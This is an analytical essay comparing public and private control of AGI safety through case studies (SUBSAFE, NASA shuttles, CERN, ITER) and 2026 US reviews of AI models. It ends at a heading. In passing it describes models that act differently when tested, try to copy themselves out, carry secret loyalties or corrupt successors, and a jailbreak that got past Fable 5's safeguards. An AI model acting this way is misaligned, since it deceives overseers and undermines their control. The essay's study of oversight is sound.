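Suppose a company worth $2 billion owns a reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The average damage is $10 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is $200,000 a year. If it considered only that loss, it would refuse to spend $1 million a year to remove the danger, while a government that counted all the damage would spend the money.

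Hausman thinks competition improved safety only because a strong regulator could shut down unsafe plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, says part of its job is to prevent economic pressure from reducing safety margins.

Slower licensing may also have made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors that were reviewed for longer before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Reviews tended to take longer where state governments took part. Longer reviews may have uncovered problems or made owners more careful, but the reactors could also have differed in ways that the analysis missed.

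### The Navy after the *Thresher*

The US Navy lost the nuclear-powered submarine *Thresher* during a test on 10 April 1963. Two months later it set up the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains its ships. SUBSAFE sets strict rules for the materials and work that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface in an emergency.

The Navy gave up some of its submarines' capability to make them safer. It limited how deep a submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until inspectors had recertified it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which studied the Navy while investigating the loss of a space shuttle. The Navy also pays for a lot of checking because, as Rear Admiral Duryea explained in a presentation on submarine safety, failure would be unacceptable and cost and schedule pressures are great.

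WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, reports that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to accidents before the *Thresher*. The Navy has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been built under SUBSAFE. Better designs and training may account for some of the improvement.

A separate organization, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on the Navy's ships. By 2003 these reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This record is impressive but too short to rule out a small risk. If the true rate were one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 5 percent chance of having none in that time.

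The US Navy's SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors programmes both keep safety decisions away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the requirements, and managers need its approval to relax them. In SUBSAFE, another group checks that everyone has followed the rules. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most political deadlines. Leaders also encourage staff to report bad news and minority opinions.

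Success can make people careless. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies major accidents, told WHRO that people who have never seen an accident may stop believing one can happen. The Navy therefore uses the loss of the *Thresher* in its training. Naval Reactors also teaches its staff about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and had given this training to more than 5,000 people by 2003.

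The Navy had strong reasons of its own to pay for SUBSAFE, since an accident would kill its sailors and destroy an expensive submarine. Like the extra fuel channels at Hanford, SUBSAFE protects something its owner badly wants to keep, so it is weaker evidence of what a government would pay to protect outsiders.

### Two space shuttles

NASA had no shareholders either, but schedule pressure contributed to the loss of two space shuttles and their crews. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that NASA lacked independent safety oversight and had let its schedule influence safety decisions too much. It recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency and enough independence from the programmes it oversaw.

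NASA created the office within months but did not give it the authority the commission wanted. Safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got much of their funding from the programmes they were checking. Congress's auditors warned in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization. A 1999 review found that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk.

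The shuttle programme also had to save money. In PBS's *Columbia Report Background*, John Logsdon, a member of the Columbia board, says the programme's budget and workforce each shrank by 40 percent in the 1990s. In 1996 NASA put one private contractor in charge of most shuttle operations and gave up tens of thousands of government inspections. The board thought this weakened an already poor safety system. A public body can therefore cut safety spending even when it makes no profit from doing so.

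The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit it during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without causing a disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of *Columbia* in orbit to look for damage, but managers decided the photographs were unnecessary. They also assumed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done if the damage was serious.

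The board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. Government Executive's *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion* (2003) reports that the board listed a rush to meet self-imposed deadlines among the causes. The schedule for building the International Space Station put particular pressure on the shuttle programme. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation over a safety concern, but the board found this was not true in practice.

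| | Navy submarine programmes | Space shuttle programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled safety requirements | A technical authority separate from the programme's managers | The programme's own managers |
| Budget | SUBSAFE was largely protected from cuts | Cut by 40% in the 1990s |
| Who could hold back an unsafe craft | Independent certifiers | No independent safety office |

NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), finished weeks before *Columbia* broke up, listed independent checks and a central technical authority among the strengths of the Navy's submarine programme. Another group proposed that year that NASA, its contractor and an independent safety office each have to approve a launch, so that any one of them could stop it. NASA knew of a better system but did not adopt it, because doing so would have taken power away from the managers who ran the shuttle.

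The board chose the Navy's programmes because they had succeeded, which limits the comparison. A fair test would also look for public bodies that had disasters despite having independent safety authorities. Spaceflight may also be more dangerous than submarine travel even when managers do everything right.

### CERN's reviews of its collider

CERN faced a question like the one about igniting the atmosphere. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at very high energies, and some people feared that the collisions might create a tiny black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. They also worried about "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might turn ordinary matter into a new form.

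CERN asked a panel of scientists to study these dangers, and in 2003 the panel concluded that the collider was safe. CERN commissioned a second review as the machine neared completion. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion. It argues mainly that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

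A cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a particle at rest. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface area is 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so there are about 250,000 of these collisions a second, or more than 3 × 10²² over 4.5 billion years. The LHC's two largest experiments were expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions between them, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes.

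This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN therefore turned to white dwarfs, the compact remains of stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If cosmic rays could create dangerous black holes, those stars should have been destroyed long ago.

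*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the controversy, criticizes how CERN used this work. Giddings and Mangano accepted that the Earth might not trap every black hole, and their case relied on eight white dwarfs with suitable properties. The 2008 review nevertheless used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety in its opening argument. The study also criticizes the review for claiming to confirm the 2003 findings after changing the main reason for them. The 2003 panel had relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, which nobody had observed and which one of its leading experts had since questioned.

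Ellis and colleagues did explain the problem of fast black holes later in their review, and they gave evaporation as a separate reason not to worry. A new argument can make a conclusion stronger. The criticism of who did the checking is harder to answer. CERN presented the 2003 panel as independent, but the first version of the 2008 review listed all five reviewers as physicists in CERN's theory division. A later version gave one of them only a Russian affiliation. Mangano was one of the five, so he helped review a safety case that relied on his own paper.

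Outsiders had little influence. Otto Rössler, a German scientist known for his work on chaos theory, calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth in just over five years. CERN did not answer him formally, but it asked a physicist at a German research institute for comments and published them. The physicist found Rössler's argument invalid and inconsistent.

The critics did not show that the collider was dangerous, and the reviewers had good evidence that it was not. But the check, like the Manhattan Project's calculation, took little more than a few physicists' time. It also came when the collider was almost finished, so finding a danger would have left CERN with a very expensive machine that it could not use. Although CERN was publicly funded and multinational, it did not let an independent body make the decision.

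### Running the collider at half its energy

CERN made a larger sacrifice after an accident. In September 2008, days after the first beams circulated, an electrical connection between two of the collider's magnets failed. Liquid helium escaped and damaged a section of the machine, and repairs took more than a year.

Engineers then worried that other connections might fail at high energy. The collider was designed for 7 tera-electronvolts (TeV) per beam, but CERN ran it at 3.5 TeV in 2010 and 2011 and at 4 TeV in 2012. CERN then shut the collider down for about two years to strengthen the connections and restarted it at 6.5 TeV in 2015.

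Lower energy made some discoveries less likely, and an American collider was competing to find the Higgs boson, the particle physicists most wanted to detect. CERN therefore gave up performance for several years despite having a rival. It could have given up more by keeping the collider off until all the connections were stronger. Running at half energy let physicists collect useful data in the meantime, and they found the Higgs boson in 2012.

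Unlike a pause to protect people outside a project, the precaution protected CERN's own equipment, so a company with a collider might have done the same. It is still useful evidence that a multinational body can accept reduced performance for a long time when its engineers agree about the danger and a failure would threaten the whole project.

### The halt at ITER

ITER is an international project in southern France to build an experimental fusion reactor. It has to satisfy the French nuclear safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). In November 2013, ASN set a "hold point" that barred ITER from welding together the first two sections of its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction, until ASN had approved several safety measures. ASN chose this stage because the welding would be very hard to undo.

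ITER expected approval on 1 February 2022. A week earlier, the regulator, ASN, wrote that it could not give its approval, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. Perrier (2022), who led ITER's safety department, explained ASN's concerns on ITER's behalf in *Tokamak assembly hold point*. ASN wanted more evidence that the concrete slab under the reactor could support it in extreme conditions, and that people nearby would have enough protection from radiation. It also had doubts about the welding, because the edges of the two sections did not line up properly.

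Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reports that the sections weighed 440 tons each and had been damaged on their way from South Korea. Perrier wrote that the halt had not yet affected the schedule and hoped that ITER could answer the regulator's questions within months. But in its report for 2022, ASN still found the evidence insufficient and asked for a new file with the finished design.

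ASN later reported that ITER had lowered the first section into place in May 2022 and removed it in 2023 for repairs. Besides the misaligned edges, pipes that cool the reactor's thermal shield were at risk of cracking. Removing the section would have been far harder if ITER had already welded it to the next one. The halt therefore probably saved some time as well as causing some delay, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the repairs.

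ITER had set its target date of 2025 with no allowance for delays, a spokesman admitted in World Nuclear News' *ITER fusion project preparing to outline revised timetable*, although similar projects might allow an extra 50 to 75 percent. Its member governments had no profits to protect, but the date they had promised could still create pressure to hurry.

ASN could resist this pressure because it did not have to deliver the reactor. It had also decided more than eight years in advance where ITER must stop, before anyone was waiting to start welding. But in April 2026 its successor accepted ITER's request to exempt the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules based on experience with ordinary nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). This may be a sensible correction, since a fusion vessel works differently, but Konisky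 and Teodoro's research is a reason to watch such exemptions closely.

### Ownership, independent checks and deadlines

The largest difference in favour of a public body is in rocket launches. The Columbia board reported that 2.9 percent of the US Air Force's launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones.

The board credited much of this to the Aerospace Corporation, which the government funds to check launches. Its staff follow each rocket from design to flight, do their own analysis and tell the Air Force in writing whether the rocket is ready. They face no pressure over cost or schedule. The failure rates are not adjusted for differences between the rockets, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

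The Air Force's advantage came at least partly from its willingness to pay for independent checks, and not from using government builders, since private contractors build its rockets too. A public AGI project could buy similar checks, but its leaders would have to accept it when the checkers said no. NASA's managers had the money to photograph *Columbia* but chose not to.

Across these cases, ownership predicts safety less well than whether someone outside the chain of command can stop the work. Private companies ran reactors safely in a competitive market under a strong regulator, while NASA, which had no such regulator, lost two shuttles. The independent authority needs its own budget and the power to refuse approval, but it can be inside the government, as the Navy's is part of the Navy.

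Public projects face deadlines even without a profit motive. NASA had a space station to build, ITER had promised its members a date, and a national AGI project might have to finish before China. The Navy is the best evidence that a government can resist such pressure, because it limited how deep some of its submarines could dive during the Cold War. But that temporary limit did not risk giving the Soviet Union a permanent advantage, whereas the leaders of an AGI project might believe that delaying for safety would give one to a rival.

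## What would secrecy and single control do to oversight?

The French nuclear regulator could halt work on ITER because it had seen the project's engineering evidence and judged it inadequate. A national AGI project would probably classify such evidence. Secrecy would help protect the project from theft, but fewer people would be able to find its mistakes.

### What secrecy protects

If a rival government steals the model's weights, the project loses its lead and the months of safety work that the lead would have allowed. With enough chips, the rival can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

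Stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help, according to a report from the research organization RAND, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects that help to include extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, who would have less freedom to leave and would work in a SCIF, a room built to keep out eavesdroppers. He also expects the government to guard the data centres.

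Some of these controls would make oversight easier. Records of who opened the weights and what the model sent out of the building could expose a dishonest employee or a model trying to copy itself to an outside computer.

### One target or several

In their research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson write that one project might be harder to steal from than many companies because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and access to the government's best protection. But a project that held the country's only leading models would give foreign spies a stronger motive to attack, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced.

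Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of having its latest model weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 41 percent, so a single project with a 20 percent chance of theft looks much safer. But if a rival can catch up only by stealing from the leading company, the relevant risk is 10 percent, and the single project's risk is twice as high. The 41 percent figure is more relevant when the companies are only a month apart, because stealing any of their models would bring the rival close to the leader.

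Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's stronger security would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to get past good defences and would have a stronger motive to try. If they are right, centralization would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states more reliably than it would preserve the American lead. They expect the government could protect several companies well enough, or require them to protect themselves, but they admit that they are not security experts. The case for centralization would be much stronger if a single project could keep its weights from China and several companies could not.

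### How secrecy hides mistakes

Suppose a project's method for detecting deception has a serious flaw, and each outside researcher who reads about it has a 2 percent chance of noticing the flaw. If the project publishes the method and 150 researchers read the paper, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one finds the flaw. If only ten people with security clearances can read it, the chance falls to 18 percent.

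The cleared reviewers could have a much better chance of finding the flaw if the project showed them the code and the training records, not just a paper. Each might then have a 20 percent chance, and the ten together would have an 89 percent chance. This assumes that they think independently, which is less likely if the project's managers choose them all.

Safety findings also have to reach the staff who need them. Suppose one team discovers that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Another team measuring whether the model can help make biological weapons needs to know this, because the model may be more capable than its test results show. Under compartmentalization the second team might never hear of it, much as the workers at Oak Ridge did not know that water made their uranium more dangerous.

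A merger could help researchers share more of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic keep discoveries from each other for commercial reasons, which would disappear if their researchers worked for the same project. The benefit would depend on security officers letting safety findings circulate more freely than other secrets. Researchers outside the project still could not repeat its experiments or correct errors in them.

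Secrecy makes it more dangerous to complain. An employee who thinks a company is being reckless can resign and speak out, at the risk of a lawsuit for revealing confidential information, but someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. Under American law, intelligence staff and contractors can instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

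That route has failed at least once. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees received it about three weeks late, after a public dispute. An AGI project outside the intelligence agencies might need its own whistleblowing rules.

A single project would also have no domestic competitor with the skill and motive to expose its faults. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competing developers have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They worry especially about secret loyalties, hidden goals that make a model serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. With fewer independent experts, someone inside the project could more easily install a secret loyalty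 unnoticed.

### Power in one place

Concentrated power would be dangerous even if the project's AI did what its operators wanted. Without competitors, the project could keep its best systems to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. Because there is only one president, it would also be closer to the government than several companies could be. The project and the government would then be less able to restrain each other. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

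Hadshar and Davidson consider ways to limit this danger. The project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they could adapt and sell. The law could also stop it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But a single project, unlike competing companies, would not lose customers by keeping its technology to itself, so it would share only as long as its leaders kept to the policy. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project with huge power from ignoring the checks on it. They judge centralization "probably net bad" for this reason, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

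Their judgment depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose centralization cut that risk by a quarter but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. Centralization would then remove two points of risk if the original risk of losing control were 8 percent, or ten points if it were 40 percent, while adding three in either case. The two effects cancel out when the original risk is 12 percent.

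Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. They also doubt that centralization would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, so the example assumes a larger benefit from a single project than they expect. Barnett and Scher think the danger is much greater, but they also expect a national project to help little, because they think it would race.

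Single control can also weaken safety work directly. The leaders of the only project could overrule their safety staff without fear of losing them to a more careful developer. After leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders set up their own company, an option that researchers in a national monopoly would not have.

### The institutions that control nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that private control would concentrate power more dangerously than government control would, because the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The American armed forces could already do that, but the constitution, the courts and officers' willingness to refuse illegal orders have restrained them. He adds that nobody tries to limit the government's nuclear power by giving several companies their own arsenals. He also writes that AI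 companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) expresses less confidence in the same institutions. It warns that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence, and calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command to prevent any person or group from using it unchecked. It also recommends balancing security with speed, which could create pressure to weaken those mechanisms.

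Aschenbrenner's comparison is weakest on obedience. A president who wanted to use the army against Congress would need thousands of people to cooperate, and many might refuse. AI systems trained to obey the project's leaders could do much of that work without refusing. Nuclear weapons also cannot be used to read citizens' messages or run a ministry, so a government can own them for decades without gaining much power over its own people.

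Even under elected control, the armed forces long put off fitting safer devices to the arsenal. Elected control is still an argument against leaving AGI to the companies, because voters can remove a president but not Altman or Dario Amodei.

### What outsiders can see at the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can require redactions because, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

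METR had already spent part of the year studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

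This access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report and allowed that the factor might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

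METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Readers therefore had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, although METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

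Companies may redact less when the evidence is less useful to competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies starting to operate without permission. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

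A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted study of the company's research speed. Anthropic refused in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety.

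OpenAI gives more outside organizations access, but on narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo is allowed to tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

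Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise.

The level of access matters because some dangers arise long before a company releases a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an internally used model that tries to corrupt its successor. Tests on the finished product would come too late. A classified project might never release a model publicly, so outsiders could check its systems only if they had access inside the project.

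Outside evaluators also need a private company's consent to examine it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, so they are more independent than the embedded evaluators Amodei has compared to them. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

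Giving outsiders access can also create security risks. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a spy who could not break into an AI company might try its evaluators instead.

### What a classified project could keep

Classified programmes already admit some outsiders. Three physicists reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons for Congress in 1990, and they could study secret designs and still publish their main criticisms. The United States has a permanent inspection body for its nuclear weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988. The board keeps inspectors at the main sites and sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly, but it cannot fine the Energy Department or close a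 plant.

In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access, and Congress strengthened the board's legal right to information the following year. A similar law could give METR's staff more secure access to a national AGI project than they have at Anthropic, because the project's leaders could not withdraw that access. But only American citizens can normally get a security clearance, so many of the best AI researchers would be excluded.

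Congressional committees could read evidence that the public could not. The House and Senate intelligence committees hold closed hearings and have cleared staff, so they could receive the kind of confidential report that Byrne requested. But the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and an AGI project might operate under similar restrictions.

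Lawmakers also need help to understand what they are told. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, received a secret briefing on a warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or outside experts. A senator in the same position would find it even harder to judge whether an AI system was deceiving its developers.

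| Check | Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 | A classified national project |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators on site | Yes, with the company's consent | Possible with clearances, and a law could require it |
| Public conclusions | Yes, with redactions | Only if officials allow it |
| Evaluators may reveal that evidence is missing | Yes, for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI | Only under a special rule |
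| Lawmakers see the full evidence | Anthropic refused a Commons committee | Yes, for selected members and staff |
| Domestic competitors look for faults | Yes | No |

A classified project could let its evaluators publish their overall judgment of the risk without the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic. A one-sentence warning that the next training run was unsafe would reveal little about how to build the system, but it could embarrass the government or show a rival that the project was in trouble. A government might therefore suppress an unfavorable judgment, as Harold Macmillan suppressed the Windscale report.

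## How have governments treated the costs of AI safety so far?

No government has built AGI, but several have had to decide how much delay and expense to impose on companies trying to build it. In 2026 the United States held back some of the most capable private models, although President Trump had taken office promising to free AI companies from regulation.

The reason for a delay matters as much as its length. Officials may delay an AI system to prevent misuse (people using it to cause harm), to keep a capability away from a rival state, or because they fear loss of control (the system acting against its operators' wishes). The long delays that advocates expect from a public AGI project are mainly a precaution against loss of control.

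### From a 90-day review to a 30-day one

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traces the change in American policy to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed the White House. By spring Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, was suggesting that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the concern was that the order could slow American companies in the race with China.

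The draft order gave the government 90 days to examine a model, but the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If they are right, a Chinese company could have matched an American model by the end of a 90-day review, whereas a 30-day review would use up a third of the lead. A review delays only the release, though, so the company can keep training its next model while it waits.

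The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), focuses on the danger that AI models could be used for hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of how well they can attack computer systems. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order never mentions loss of control, and it would not cover a model that deceived its own developers but was poor at hacking.

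The order also rules out any mandatory licence. One reaction on the forum LessWrong, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, still counted the order as a win for officials who worry about safety and a loss for the administration faction around David Sacks. On this account, the officials worried about safety got most of what they wanted except the longer review.

### Two models withdrawn

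Ten days later the government went much further than the order. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

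The government's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could do the same. The company had an interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

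Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Suppose a million requests include 100 that use the technique, and the classifier raises the rate of false alarms by half a percentage point. It would stop at least 99 of the 100 and block about 5,000 more harmless requests. If attackers can get the same help from other models, the classifier noticeably inconveniences customers and adds very little safety.

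The withdrawal is still good evidence that a government can disregard commercial pressure. A company would be unlikely to withdraw its best product from everyone for 19 days over a weakness this small. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

But Anthropic and its customers bore nearly all the cost of the directive, whereas the leaders of a national project would be holding back a system that they wanted to use themselves. The directive also restricted access by nationality. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them, an exception that officials would have had no reason to make if they feared that the model would escape human control.

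When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said one aim was to strengthen American leadership in AI. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

### Approval in practice

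On 26 June OpenAI was ready to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone. At the government's request, the company limited the release to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

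TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials approved customers case by case. They hoped intelligence agencies could find threats before criminals and hostile governments got access. The concern was again misuse. OpenAI's own tests had rated the model below the company's "Critical" level for hacking. The administration cleared the full release on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

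The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these two cases made a voluntary process compulsory, since every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects that outsiders can't tell. The administration finished its review framework in early August and kept it private, so officials could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for political reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the White House called in the leading companies that week to clear up the confusion.

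Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the restrictions slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A national project would face the same criticism whenever it delayed its work for safety reasons.

Gan's model of the AI race separates the danger of models in use from the danger of training stronger ones. The delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reduced only the danger from use. OpenAI could keep training GPT-5.6's successor throughout the preview, and the directive to Anthropic slowed research only to the extent that foreign employees lost access to the new model.

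### A pause in research

The government's request about cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, did concern research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. According to Wheatley, Anthropic reportedly stopped in October and the other two in November, but Wheatley also dates the order to about the beginning of December.

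Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that both had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose. They have also restricted access to their cryptographic research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

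This is the best American evidence that a government will slow down even when it has a rival. The administration wants to beat China, yet it asked American companies to stop work in a field where China might catch up. One of Wheatley's sources said Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated for that reason. If Anthropic did stop in October, the pause had lasted at least a month by early December. That is a substantial part of a 90-day lead, though the pause applied to only one field.

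The rivalry was also a reason for the pause, because intelligence officials feared Chinese spies would steal the work and use it to break encryption themselves. When a discovery is easy to steal, pausing can protect a lead rather than shrink it. A pause to study whether a model was deceptive would lack that advantage unless officials also thought the model was about to be stolen.

The research would not necessarily stop for good, either. The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for it and demand to see any new code-breaking discovery first. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the agency's motives are hard to judge because it both gathers intelligence and protects American systems. The plan may be impractical, since many of the researchers are foreign and other countries can do the same mathematics.

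The government did accept the cost of warning the public, which the planners of the Trinity test had refused. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations to replace vulnerable encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected. Wheatley reports that bitcoin, which depends on encryption, lost more than 20 percent of its value after the disclosures. The warning came only after months of secret discussion, but it gave outsiders a chance to protect themselves.

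VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without telling the public. If officials stopped any of those models for being deceptive or hard to control, the government has been more cautious about loss of control than its public actions suggest.

### The White House Accord

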